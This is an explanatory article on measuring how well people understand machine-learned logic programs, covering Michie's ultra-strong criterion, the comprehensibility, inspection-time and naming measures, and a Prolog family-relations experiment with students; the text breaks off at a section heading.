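# Operational tests of interpretability: applying, timing and naming a learned concept

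## Why test understanding by what people can do

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what a machine has learned. Researchers use the word for several different things, most of them hard to measure. An operational test measures how well people can use a learned concept, which may be a rule, a category or a strategy that a machine has extracted from examples. People study the concept and then perform a task with it, such as applying it to new cases or naming it correctly. The investigator counts the correct answers and often records how long people take.

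The model for such tests is the reading comprehension test that schools give children. For example, a child reads that people long believed chimpanzees were the cleverest animals after humans, and that there is now proof that dolphins may be cleverer still. The child is then asked which animals people think may be the cleverest. The text doesn't state the answer in that form, so the child has to infer it. The child's score is the share of questions answered correctly.

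Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues applied this idea to machine learning in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). Instead of a text, their participants had time to study a short logic program, a set of if-then rules that defines a relation. They then answered questions whose answers follow from the program but do not appear in it. This test has the same weakness as the school test. A participant who already knows the relation can answer without studying the program closely, much as a child who already knows about dolphins can answer without reading the text closely.

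### Michie's three criteria

The wish that machines should teach people what they learn is older than any test of it. The British computer scientist Donald Michie worked for years on programs that learn from examples. Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, listed intelligibility to the user as a further aim of machine learning, alongside information that is more accurate, more plentiful or cheaper to deliver. Six years later Michie (1988), in *Machine Learning in the Next Five Years*, proposed three criteria, which Muggleton and colleagues restate as follows:

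- Weak: the system's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- Strong: the system also puts its hypotheses into symbolic form, for instance as rules.
- Ultra-strong: the system also teaches the hypothesis to people, who then perform better than they would after studying the training data alone.

The strong criterion concerns only the form of the output, so a system that prints ten thousand unreadable rules meets it. The ultra-strong criterion requires people who read the rules to do better than people who learned from the raw examples without help (the control condition known as self-learning). If the examples are enough to teach the concept, even a perfectly clear explanation adds nothing and the system fails. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai et al., 2020) found that some machine-learned rules even left people worse off than self-learning did.

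In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, a report to the US Army, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) wanted machines that could tutor experts in domains too complex for anyone to master unaided. Their example was the chess endgame of king and two bishops against king and queen, which has about a hundred million positions. A computer can list the best move for every position, but the resulting table contains no concept that a player could learn. Michie and Hayes-Michie asked thirteen grandmasters to divide one long solution from such a table into phases of play. Three replied, and none of them wanted their comments used publicly. The report also makes a safety argument. Computers were about to take over functions such as air-traffic control and nuclear accident warning, which Michie and Hayes-Michie thought dangerous unless both computers and people could interpret the rules.

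Michie measured quality by both predictive accuracy and comprehensibility, but the field kept only accuracy. Tom Mitchell's 1997 definition of machine learning already leaves comprehensibility out. Muggleton (2024), in *Inductive Programming*, a lecture course at Imperial College London, attributes this to uncertainty about how to measure comprehensibility. That is probably only part of the reason, since statistical methods also won users by predicting well, but a criterion is easy to drop when no one knows how to measure it. In 2018 Muggleton and colleagues judged that most of modern machine learning met only the weak criterion. Inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning, meets the strong criterion because it learns logic programs from examples. Even in this branch, Muggleton and colleagues knew of no documented attempt to test the ultra-strong criterion before their own.

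The criterion is still in use. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, surveys machines that form hypotheses and run experiments, and argues that ultra-strong learning should be a central objective for them. He worries that a language model can write a persuasive account of a discovery that has little to do with how it was made. He therefore proposes evaluating such systems with controlled studies of whether scientists taught by the machine can then predict observations, design experiments or solve problems that they could not before. His evidence that a machine can pass such a test is the 2018 work on logic programs.

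### Model size, ratings and performance

Most claims about interpretability rest on something easier than teaching people and testing them. Researchers commonly point to a property of the model, usually its size: few rules, few nodes in a decision tree, or few non-zero weights in an equation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) describe researchers declaring a class of models interpretable and then presenting an algorithm that finds good models within it. They grant that such choices are often reasonable, but object that much of this practice relies on a sense that one will know interpretability when one sees it. The practice doesn't show whether all models in the class are equally interpretable, or how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples.

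The preference for small models rests on the idea of simulatability, which broadly means how well people can predict a model's output on new inputs. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives a stricter version, in which a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. He also points out that "size" can mean the size of the whole model or the number of steps in a single prediction. A decision tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions along every path has 1,023 question nodes and 1,024 end points, too many for anyone to hold in mind at once, but any single prediction takes only ten steps. Lipton concludes that no class of model is interpretable by nature, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

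Simulatability is a claim about people, but researchers often do not test it with people. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of supposedly interpretable methods, limits the depth of its decision trees to make them simulatable. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) instead reports a survey in which people answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and it measures simulatability by the share of correct answers. It also notes that no fixed protocol exists; an earlier study used the gap between a person's estimate and the model's actual output. Two papers can therefore both report on "simulatability" but measure different things.

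Another approach is to ask people to rate an explanation on a scale or choose the better of two shown side by side. This takes little time and at least involves the people whose understanding is in question. But people may prefer an explanation for reasons other than understanding it. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest, for instance, that experts may prefer a larger model because it confirms facts they already know. Experiments are needed to determine whether ratings track performance, and later sections discuss this question.

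Performance tests give people a task with a right answer. In forward simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim call it, a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. The correct answer is whatever the model would produce, even when that output is wrong, so the test separates understanding of the model from knowledge of the subject. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what change to the input would produce a different one.

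Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task, so that lay people can take part and the investigator can control the difficulty. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a formal stand-in, such as model size or the number of rules. Ratings and forward simulation both count as human-grounded, so these categories do not separate studies of what people like from studies of what they can do.

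Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a functional stand-in most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it, so a claim that smaller trees are more interpretable depends on an earlier human study, which may not exist. They also ask that the evaluation match the claim. Tests with logic programs are human-grounded, because the participants are mostly students and the programs are a few lines long. These tests can support claims about what makes a definition easy to apply, but they are weak evidence about whether a hospital's risk model helps its doctors.

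Performance also has a limit as a test of understanding. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, give the example of a rule that assigns a patient or an object to a class when one measurement is above 5, another is below 7 and a third is above 10. An expert can apply the rule without error and still have no idea why it should hold. Kovalerchuk and colleagues call such a model explainable but not yet explained, and reserve "explained" for a model that the expert also accepts based on domain knowledge. Tests of application measure only whether people can use a model correctly, but for many purposes that is what matters, and an investigator can score it.

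### How to read a learned rule

The program that Muggleton and colleagues use to introduce their test is in Prolog, a programming language for logic. It has three rules and two facts. The first rule defines the relation that the questions are about:

```
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y).
```

The second and third rules define `p1`, the relation on which the first rule depends:

```
p1(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
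p1(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
```

The two facts concern a family of three people:

```
father(john,mary).
mother(mary,harry).
```

The predicates `p`, `p1`, `father` and `mother` each stand for a relation. Lower-case names inside the brackets are individuals, so `father(john,mary)` means that John is the father of Mary. Capital letters are variables, which can stand for anyone. The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma between two conditions means "and". The first rule therefore means that X stands in relation p to Y if X stands in relation p1 to some Z, and that Z stands in relation p1 to Y. Two rules with the same predicate on the left are alternatives, so X stands in relation p1 to Y if X is the father or the mother of Y. A variable keeps its value only within a single rule, so the Y in the first rule is unrelated to the Y in the second.

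Suppose the question is `p(john,harry)`: does John stand in relation p to Harry?

1. Put John for X and Harry for Y in the first rule. The task is now to find a Z for which both `p1(john,Z)` and `p1(Z,harry)` hold.
2. Take `p1(john,Z)` first. By the second rule it holds if John is the father of Z. The facts include `father(john,mary)`, so Z can be Mary.
3. Z now has to be Mary in the other condition too, which becomes `p1(mary,harry)`. The second rule would need `father(mary,harry)`, and there is no such fact. The third rule needs `mother(mary,harry)`, and that fact is there.
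4. Both conditions hold, so the answer is true.

Prolog returns false for the reverse query, `p(harry,john)`. It requires someone whose father or mother is Harry, but the facts list no such person, and Prolog treats anything it cannot derive as false.

Many readers will have noticed by now that p1 means "parent" and p means "grandparent". They can skip the four steps and answer from what they know about families. A reader who never notices can still get every question right by working through the rules, but will take longer and be more likely to make mistakes. A correct answer alone doesn't show which method the reader used, which is one reason to also record whether people can name a concept and how long they take.

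### Public, private and invented predicates

Whether people can take the quicker route depends on the names. Muggleton and colleagues call a predicate public for a group of people if it is part of every member's background knowledge, and private otherwise. For people who read English, `father` is a public name. A technical term can be public for chemists but private for everyone else.

An investigator can turn public names into private ones without touching the logic. Put `q1` for `father` and `q2` for `mother`, and replace the people with two-letter codes:

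```
p(X,Y)  :- p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y).
p1(X,Y) :- q1(X,Y).
p1(X,Y) :- q2(X,Y).

q1(ab,ac).
q2(ac,ag).
```

The question `p(ab,ag)` has the same answer as before and takes the same four steps, with `ac` in place of Mary. But a reader can no longer get help from knowing what fathers and mothers are. This deals with the weakness of the dolphin question, because an investigator can see how much of a good score came from the program and how much from prior knowledge.

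The predicate `p1` has a different origin. Nobody supplied it. A learning system that knows only about fathers and mothers can define the grandparent relation without it, but then it needs a separate rule for each kind of grandparent:

- the father's father: `p(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y).`
- the father's mother: `p(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), father(Z,Y).`
- the mother's father: `p(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).`
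- the mother's mother: `p(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).`

With `p1` as an auxiliary relation, three rules replace these four. Defining great-grandparents takes eight rules without the auxiliary and still only three with it. A relation that spans n generations takes 2ⁿ rules without the auxiliary, because each link in the chain can be a father or a mother.

An auxiliary relation that the system adds in this way is an invented predicate. Formally, a predicate is an invention if the learned program defines it and the background knowledge does not. Taken literally, this definition also covers the target `p`, but Muggleton and colleagues use the term only for auxiliaries such as `p1`. Whether a predicate is invented is separate from whether it is private. In the second program, `q1` is private but not invented, because it came with the data. In both programs, `p1` is invented, and it is also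 private because the system has no word for "parent" to attach to it.

An invented predicate thus makes the program shorter but adds an unexplained symbol. A reader who works out that `p1` means "parent" benefits from the shorter text, while one who doesn't has to go through two more rules each time `p1` appears. King, writing about scientific discovery, notes that traditional methods of predicate invention have often produced intermediate concepts with no clear meaning. He expects large language models to help by proposing names and definitions for these concepts, but says that each proposal must then be tested with logical checks and experiments.

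## The definitions of comprehensibility, inspection time and naming

To compare two learned programs, an investigator has to decide who takes the test, how long they may study, whether they may look back at the program, and what counts as a correct answer. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues (2017) made these choices in a short list of definitions in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*. To their knowledge, theirs was the first operational definition of the comprehensibility of a logic program. A year later, the same five people, publishing as Muggleton and colleagues, repeated the list and added measures for learning from examples.

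### Application, time and naming

The main measure is comprehensibility, written C(S,P), where S is a population of people and P is a program. It is the mean accuracy with which people from S can use P to classify new material sampled at random from P's domain, after studying P briefly and without seeing it again. If ten people answer seven questions each and get 56 of the 70 right, the estimate of C is 0.8.

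The material has to be new so that people cannot answer from memory. "Without further sight" means that they have to remember the rule, although participants in the experiments saw the program again alongside the questions. Random sampling stops the investigator from picking easy cases, but it can let people score well without understanding the rule. The family tree in the experiments has 17 people, which gives 272 ordered pairs of different people. Only 16 of these pairs are a grandparent and a grandchild, so someone who answered "false" every time would score about 94 percent on a random sample. Schmid and colleagues used a fixed set of questions instead, and the answer to four of their five true-or-false questions about grandparents is "true". The definition does not correct for guessing, so a value of C means little unless one knows what a guesser would score on the same questions.

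The study must be brief because, with unlimited time and paper, a trained programmer could work through almost any short program by hand and reach a C of 1. The definition sets no time limit, so there is a second measure. Inspection time, T(S,P), is the mean time that people from S spend studying P before they apply it.

Two further measures concern names. Predicate recognition, R(S,p), is the share of people from S who give the correct public name to a predicate p seen only under a private name. R is measured separately for each predicate, so a program with an invented predicate has two values of R, one for the target relation and one for the auxiliary. Naming time, N(S,p), is the mean time that people study the program before giving p a public name. The definition doesn't require the name to be correct, so a quick wrong guess lowers N as much as a quick right answer. It also doesn't cover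 people who never give a name.

The 2018 additions concern a set of training examples E and the program M(E) that a learning algorithm M produces from them. Unaided comprehension, C(S,E), is people's mean accuracy on new cases after briefly studying only the examples. Machine-aided comprehension, C(S,M(E)), is their mean accuracy after briefly studying the learned program. Comparing the two makes sense only if answers in both conditions are scored against the hidden target concept. For C(S,P), answers are scored against the output of P, so someone who perfectly applies a faulty learned program will have a high score for C(S,P) and a low one for C(S,M(E)).

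Ai and colleagues later added the target program, D, to the notation. They use C(D,H,E) for unaided comprehension by a group of people, H, and C_ex(D,H,M(E)) for comprehension with a machine's explanation. In their version, people study an explanation based on M(E), such as a text or a picture, rather than M(E) itself, so the score also depends on how well someone has translated the program.

All these measures are averages over people, and their values depend on what those people already know. Even the distinction between public and private names depends on the population S. Schmid and colleagues first tried their material on sixteen computer science students at Imperial College London with a strong background in Prolog. Thirteen answered every question correctly, and Schmid and colleagues concluded that this group gained nothing from public names. Cognitive science students in Osnabrück,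 who had less training in Prolog, did gain from them. A program's comprehensibility is therefore relative to a population, and figures from two studies are comparable only if the participants are similar. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), a proposal for software engineers, similarly recommends that any requirement for someone to understand a system specify who is to understand it, what they are to understand, what support they may use and what counts as evidence.

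### Counting symbols

Textual complexity, Sz(P), is the only measure on the list that does not involve people. It is the number of occurrences of predicate symbols, function symbols and variables in the program. Brackets, commas and the sign `:-` don't count. The shorter of the two programs for "grandfather" has two rules, of which this is the first:

```
p(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
```

The second rule has `mother` in place of the second `father`. Each rule has three predicate symbols and six occurrences of variables, nine in total, so the two-rule program has size 18. The family programs contain no function symbols, and every relation in them holds between two people, so each mention of a relation adds three to the count, one for the predicate and two for its variables.

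With the invented predicate `p1` for "parent", a single rule replaces these two:

```
p(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), p1(Z,Y).
```

This rule also has nine symbols, and the two rules that define `p1` add six each, for a total of 21. Both papers print the new rule as `p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), father(Z,Y).`, which is the same size but defines a grandparent on the father's side, male or female. If the participants saw it in that form, anyone who read it correctly would not have called it "grandfather".

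The program for "ancestor" is recursive, meaning its definition refers to itself. X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y or a parent of one of Y's ancestors. Without `p1`, each condition needs two rules, one for fathers and one for mothers. The rules for fathers are `p(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).` for the first condition and `p(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), p(Z,Y).` for the second.

With `p1`, the single rule `p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Y).` replaces the first pair, and the single rule `p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), p(Z,Y).` replaces the second. The sizes for all four relations are as follows.

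| Relation | Sz without "parent" | Sz with "parent" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 × 9 = 18 | 9 + 12 = 21 | +3 |
| Grandparent | 4 × 9 = 36 | 9 + 12 = 21 | −15 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 × 12 = 96 | 12 + 12 = 24 | −72 |
| Ancestor | 2 × 6 + 2 × 9 = 30 | 6 + 9 + 12 = 27 | −3 |

The two rules that define `p1` always take 12 symbols, but they let the program drop every rule that differs from another only in having "mother" where the other has "father". For "grandfather", this removes one rule of nine symbols, so the program gets longer by three. For "ancestor", it removes one rule of six symbols and one of nine, so the program gets shorter by three. For "great-grandparent", it removes seven rules of 12 symbols each, so the program gets shorter by 72. In general, a chain of n parent links takes 3(n+1)·2ⁿ symbols without `p1` and 3(n+1) + 12 with it. "Great-great-grandparent", which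 has four links, would take 240 symbols without `p1` and 27 with it.

Sz is easy to compute but leaves out a lot. It is the same whether a program's names are public or private, and Schmid and colleagues themselves describe "ancestor" as small in text but high in cognitive complexity. Kushwaha, Srinivasa Ragavan and Roy (2025), in *A Measure Based Generalizable Approach to Understandability*, collect other measures from software engineering, including the number of independent paths through a program, the number of breaks and nestings in its flow, and the distance between where it defines something and where it uses it. That distance matters for invented predicates, whose definitions are in separate rules. Kushwaha and colleagues class all these as measures of memory cost, one of their six dimensions of understandability. Another is semantic fit, which includes how well the parts of an explanation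 or an analogy match.

A short text can also take a lot of work to apply. Michie used the term "human window" for the programs that people can manage. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes it as a class of programs with the right balance of storage and computational complexity. Nobody could memorise a complete table of chess endgame positions, though using one takes almost no calculation. A few lines of recursive code are easy to memorise, but a reader may need many steps to get an answer from them.

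Ai and colleagues tried to measure the mental effort of running a program in one's head, which they called its cognitive cost. A variable scores 1, a constant scores one point per character, and a relation scores 1 plus the total for everything inside its brackets. A program's cognitive cost for a given question is the sum of the scores of everything that must be evaluated to reach the answer. In noughts and crosses, for example, a board scores 10, one point for the predicate and nine for the squares. The question of which move is possible from a given board scores 12, the line with the answer scores 21 and the final "true" scores 1, giving a cognitive cost of 34.

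Unlike Sz, this measure changes with the question. One learned program has eight rules but takes less effort to run than another with six, except for immediate wins, because its extra predicate counts pairs and so saves the player from searching ahead. However, the values the measure uses are stipulated. For example, it counts the letters in a name, though few readers take in a familiar name letter by letter.

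### The five hypotheses

Schmid and colleagues proposed four hypotheses that link these measures, and Muggleton and colleagues added a fifth. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

- H1: C ∝ 1/T. People take a long time to commit themselves to an answer when they find a program hard to understand. If so, an investigator could use time, which is easier to measure, as a proxy for a lack of comprehension.
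- H2: C ∝ R. People make sense of a private predicate by matching it to something they already know, so those who find the name should also answer more questions correctly.
- H3: C ∝ 1/Sz. An invented predicate that a program uses several times compresses the text, and a more compact definition may be easier to understand.
- H4: R ∝ 1/N. Someone who needs a long time to name a predicate is unlikely to get it right, so naming time could stand in for recognition.
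- H5: C(S,M(E)) ≥ C(S,E). This is Michie's ultra-strong criterion in symbols: the learned program should teach people more than the examples do.

In these hypotheses, "proportional" means only that one quantity tends to rise or fall with the other, and the investigators tested H1 with an ordinary correlation. The word cannot have its mathematical meaning here. If C were proportional to 1/Sz, readers who were perfect on the 24-symbol program for great-grandparents would be right only a quarter of the time on the 96-symbol version, which is worse than guessing on true-or-false questions.

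They also tested H1 across participants rather than programs. C and T are averages over a population, so each program has one value of each, and four programs give four points. Their version says that participants who comprehend a program give more correct answers in less time. Either version can be true without the other. For example, a hard program may slow everyone down, while the careful, slow readers of any one program do best.

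The sign ≥ in H5 allows a tie, whereas Michie required people to do better. The experiment followed Michie and tested for a significant improvement. Muggleton and colleagues add that H5 can hold only if the machine has first learned the concept well. They regard H1, H2 and H5 as confirmed and H3 and H4 as partly confirmed.

### Definitions that compare

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, turned C into a comparison. For a given task, model 1 is more comprehensible than model 2 if a user makes fewer mistakes when applying model 1 to new random samples than when applying model 2. This suits the usual situation, in which someone has to choose between two models and doesn't know whether a C of 0.8 is good. Guessing is also less of a problem because it helps both models, although both could still score close to chance.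 A model that puts every case in the same class would count as more comprehensible than almost any other, because nobody can apply it wrongly. The comparison is therefore most useful between models that predict about equally well.

As a variant of their definition, Fürnkranz and colleagues cite one based on improvement, from Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *TIP*. A procedure passes information to a target, which may be a person or a simple model. The procedure is δ-interpretable if the target's expected error afterwards is at most δ times its error before:

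e(after) ≤ δ · e(before)

If an engineer's error rate falls from 40 percent to 10 percent, δ is 0.25. Values near 0 are best, and a value above 1 means the target got worse. Fürnkranz and colleagues paraphrase this as an improvement "by a factor of δ", which could wrongly suggest that a large δ is good. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare the procedure to a teacher whose pupil takes the same kind of test before and after the lesson.

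The two definitions treat prior knowledge differently. Someone who already knows what a grandparent is may get a C of 1 without having learned anything from the program. This person's error is zero beforehand and can't be reduced, so δ is uninformative. But a before-and-after comparison also counts what the pupil learned from practice as an effect of the teaching. The ultra-strong criterion avoids this by comparing teaching with self-learning.

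Dhurandhar and colleagues also count it as interpretability when a complex model improves a simple linear one. This reasonably measures how well information passes from one model to another, but it is relevant to human understanding only if people understand the linear model, which would need to be tested.

### Whether applying a rule amounts to understanding it

One objection to C is that people can follow a rule they do not understand. In *Relational and Instrumental Understanding*, Skemp (1976) described this in mathematics teaching as "rules without reasons". He contrasted it with knowing both what to do and why, and wrote that until recently he had not regarded following rules without reasons as understanding at all. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anyone could apply it correctly after a few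 seconds, so its C would be close to 1, but it fits nothing people know about the weather.

This objection is stronger against some rules than others. The program for "grandparent" is a definition, so it needs no explanation of why a parent's parent is a grandparent. Someone who can tell whether the relation holds for any two people has understood everything in the program. The temperature rule is a claim about the world, and C doesn't test whether people can explain why it should be true.

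Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, distinguish "comprehension" (knowing that something is so) from "enabledness" (knowing how to do something). Either can be shallow or deep. Their example is a short program that prints the song about 99 bottles. A person with shallow enabledness can make it start at 77, while one with deep enabledness can restructure it so that it no longer prints "1 bottles". Applying a rule to new cases is closest to shallow enabledness, so what Schmid and colleagues call comprehensibility largely falls outside Buschmeier and colleagues' definition of comprehension. They do, however, expect comprehension and enabledness to depend on each other, and complex actions to require some comprehension.

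Naming a concept correctly, or nearly so, also doesn't guarantee applying it correctly. Some participants in the family experiment gave "grandparent" its inverse name, such as "grandchildren". A reader who identifies the right pair of relatives but reverses the direction comes close to the right name and still gets questions wrong. In language models, the gap between naming and application can be large. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94 percent of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, the models failed about 40 percent of the tasks that required producing or editing an example of it. Their accuracy in classifying examples was roughly halfway between chance and perfect.

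The reverse case, in which someone can apply a concept but not name it, is just as easy to find. One participant who saw the private version of "grandparent" described it as X and Y being "connected via an internode". That description is nearly enough to answer the questions, but it isn't a public name. If a population has no word for a concept, as is often true of concepts that neural networks learn, nobody can give it a correct public name, however well they apply it.

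The best reply to the objection is that any evidence of understanding is a performance. A person who explains why a rule holds is also performing a task, and can do it by rote. Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that the only way to know one understands a concept is to test oneself on a relevant task. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts Speith and colleagues' condition that someone understands a thing if and only if they have one or several abilities related to understanding it. These range from recognising the content to designing it. On this view, a person who applies the temperature rule mechanically has one such ability but lacks others. The remedy is to add tasks, such as asking the person what would happen if the calendar changed, or asking them to find the mistake in a faulty version of the rule.

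Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a handful of questions can be enough to test whether someone understands a concept. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every possible case as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. Let F be the set of interpretations that people actually arrive at. A keystone set K is a minimal set of questions such that any f in F that agrees with f* on all of K must be f* itself. K can be small because people misunderstand concepts in only a few regular ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question can reveal the mistake.

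For "grandparent", the wrong names that participants gave included "grandfather" and "grandson". Someone who read p as "grandfather" would get `p(mary,jo)` wrong, because Mary is Jo's grandmother. Someone who read it as "grandson" would get `p(bob,bill)` wrong, because Bob is the grandson and the program returns false. But the "grandfather" reading would still give five correct answers out of seven, a score of 0.71. Someone who took p to mean "ancestor" could get all seven right, since none of the questions involves a parent and child or a great-grandparent, and the multiple-choice options list only grandparents and grandchildren. Adding the question `p(john,harry)` would have revealed this mistake, because John is Harry's father.

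Applying a rule correctly is good evidence that people know what it says, as long as the questions separate the correct reading from the likely misreadings. A mean score can hide a misreading, so it helps to report which questions people got wrong. Writing such questions requires knowing the likely misreadings. Mancoridis and colleagues claim that there are few and give examples, but do not test the claim. An investigator can collect misreadings in a pilot study by asking people to describe the rule in their own words.

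There is a precedent for this approach in *Computing machinery and intelligence*. Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with another question, because he thought it absurd to settle the meaning of the words by a survey. C likewise replaces the question of whether people understand a program with whether they can use it. That may be what matters to someone who has to apply a rule at work, but it isn't enough for a scientist who wants to know why the rule holds.

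### Time and naming as indicators

H1 calls inspection time a proxy for understanding, not a definition of it. Readers can finish quickly because they saw the point at once, already knew the concept or gave up, and they can take a long time because they are confused or careful. T is therefore informative only together with C. C is itself defined as the accuracy that people reach after brief study, and it would be clearer if reported with the study time. If people reach 90 percent accuracy in applying one program after a minute of study and another after twenty minutes, the first program is easier, but C alone would not show the difference.

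The papers are less clear about the status of naming. Under H2, comprehensibility and recognition are separate things that go together. But in the table summarising their results, Muggleton and colleagues word H2 as "Comprehensibility means to be able to give a meaningful name to a program". If that were a definition, H2 would be true by definition, leaving nothing to test. That definition would also exclude the reader with the internode, who can use the rule.

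Naming measures whether people connect the rule with what they already know, which application does not. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore think that the naming tests go beyond the purely syntactic understanding that C captures. But a reader who decides that a rule means "grandfather" will answer later questions from knowledge of grandfathers, and will be wrong wherever the learned rule differs from the familiar concept. The naming score also depends on the investigator's idea of the correct name, and for the rule that the two papers print for "grandfather", the expected name is wrong.

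## The family-relations experiment, which measured all three at once

In spring 2016, Schmid and colleagues gave students short Prolog programs about family relations. They recorded how many questions each student answered correctly, how long the student took and whether the student could name the relation. All three measures came from the same students and programs, so the researchers could test whether accuracy, speed and naming were related. Muggleton and colleagues report this experiment again in their 2018 paper, as the first of two experiments.

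### Participants and procedure

Sixteen students took part in the pilot at Imperial College London, working on paper. They answered the questions on each program before naming the relation, and needed about 20 minutes for four programs. Thirteen made no mistakes, and most also found the right names. This showed that the material was clear, but because most students got full marks, the pilot couldn't show what makes one program harder than another. About a third of the students wrote notes on their sheets, and some of these notes showed that the student had named the relations before answering, without being asked to. Schmid and colleagues assumed that these students did so because a name made the questions easier.

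The main experiment followed a month later at the University of Osnabrück, with 87 cognitive science students who had all passed at least one semester of Prolog. Three did not finish. Schmid and colleagues excluded six more who had ticked "don't know" on over half the questions, which left 78.

The students worked online at their own pace during a class. After a practice problem about siblings, everyone saw the same four relations in the same order: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. For each relation, the first page showed the facts, the program and a diagram of the family tree. The next page repeated all of this and added either the first question or a request to name the relation. Students could not go back to an earlier page.

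Schmid and colleagues varied three things:

- **Names.** One half of the students saw `father`, `mother` and first names such as Bill. The other half saw `q1`, `q2` and two-letter codes.
- **Time of naming.** One half had to name each relation before answering the questions on it, the other half afterwards.
- **The invented predicate.** Each student saw two programs with `p1`, the auxiliary relation for "parent", and two without it. Some had `p1` for grandfather and great-grandparent, others for grandparent and ancestor.

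This 2 × 2 × 2 design divides the 78 students into eight groups of about ten. In every version, the questions were about a relation named `p`, so even students who saw `father` and `mother` had to work out what `p` meant.

### The questionnaire and its guessing score

Students answered seven questions about each relation. Five asked whether the relation holds between two people, for example `p(bill,bob)`, with the options "true", "false" and "don't know". The other two asked who could fill a gap, such as the X in `p(X,bob)`, which asks for everyone who stands in relation p to Bob. The options for that question were "false", Bill, Alice, both of them, and "don't know". The score is the number of correct answers, from 0 to 7.

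Someone who guesses every answer has a one-half chance of being right on each of the five true-or-false questions and a one-quarter chance on each of the other two. Their expected score is 5 × ½ + 2 × ¼ = 3, which corresponds to a comprehensibility of 0.43, and about one guesser in eight would get five or more right. A student who knows nothing and ticks "don't know" every time scores 0. The score therefore depends partly on how willing people are to guess.

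A student can score even higher by guessing on the sheet for "grandparent". Four of the five true-or-false answers are "true", and on both of the other questions the correct option is the longest one, which lists two people. A student who ticked "true" throughout and chose the longest option twice would score 6 out of 7 without reading the program. There is no sign that anyone did this, but even a slight preference for "true" would raise the average score.

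### Accuracy and names

Two raters judged whether each name for `p` was correct. The table gives the mean score out of 7, with the number of students in brackets. The last column combines the three groups.

| Relation | Correct name | Incorrect name | No name | All 78 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) | 5.68 |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) | 5.91 |
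| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) | 6.24 |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) | 4.16 |

Dividing the last column by seven gives comprehensibility values of 0.81, 0.84, 0.89 and 0.59. The highest value belongs to "great-grandparent", which has by far the longest program when written without `p1`. One would expect the opposite if length made programs hard (H3). But participants saw "great-grandparent" third, after two similar relations, so practice may have outweighed the effect of length.

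"Ancestor" was the hardest of the four relations, which may well be because its program is recursive. But it also came last, and Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness or loss of motivation could explain the low scores. They planned a follow-up experiment in which the order varies. They also point out that the fixed order can't distort comparisons within one relation, such as between public and private names, because everyone met that relation at the same stage.

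Most of the wrong names were close to correct. Those for "grandparent" and "great-grandparent" were often too specific, such as "greatgrandson", while those for "ancestor" were usually too general, such as "related". Some students described only the tree in front of them, as in "parent of parent with 2 children".

Others gave "grandparent" an inverse name such as "grandchildren". A student who took `p(X,Y)` to mean that X is a grandchild of Y would have got all seven questions wrong. The published means and standard deviations allow at most four scores of zero among the 73 students who gave this relation a name. Most of those who wrote "grandchildren" therefore probably understood the relation but gave the name of its inverse.

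On all four relations, students who found the correct name scored 1 to 2.7 answers higher than those who gave a wrong one. Each difference is significant (p < 0.001), and Schmid and colleagues count H2, the hypothesis that comprehension and naming go together, as confirmed. The few students who gave no name scored lowest. Some of that gap may reflect caution, because people who would rather leave a name blank than get it wrong may also tick "don't know" more often.

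### Accuracy and time

Students spent about five minutes on the first relation, including naming it, and got faster with each one after that. Schmid and colleagues suggest that the students no longer needed to study the tree and the facts as closely.

Across all relations, score and time had a moderate correlation of −0.38 (p ≤ 0.001), so students who took longer tended to score lower. This rules out the simplest way time could mislead, which is that students finished faster by sacrificing accuracy. Differences in time account for only about 14 percent of the variation in scores. If each student contributed four results to the calculation, the p-value is too low, but a correlation of this size would be significant even with one result per student.

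Excluding six students may have made the correlation look stronger. Someone who clicks "don't know" on most questions will usually finish quickly with a low score, the opposite of the pattern H1 predicts.

### Naming first did not raise scores

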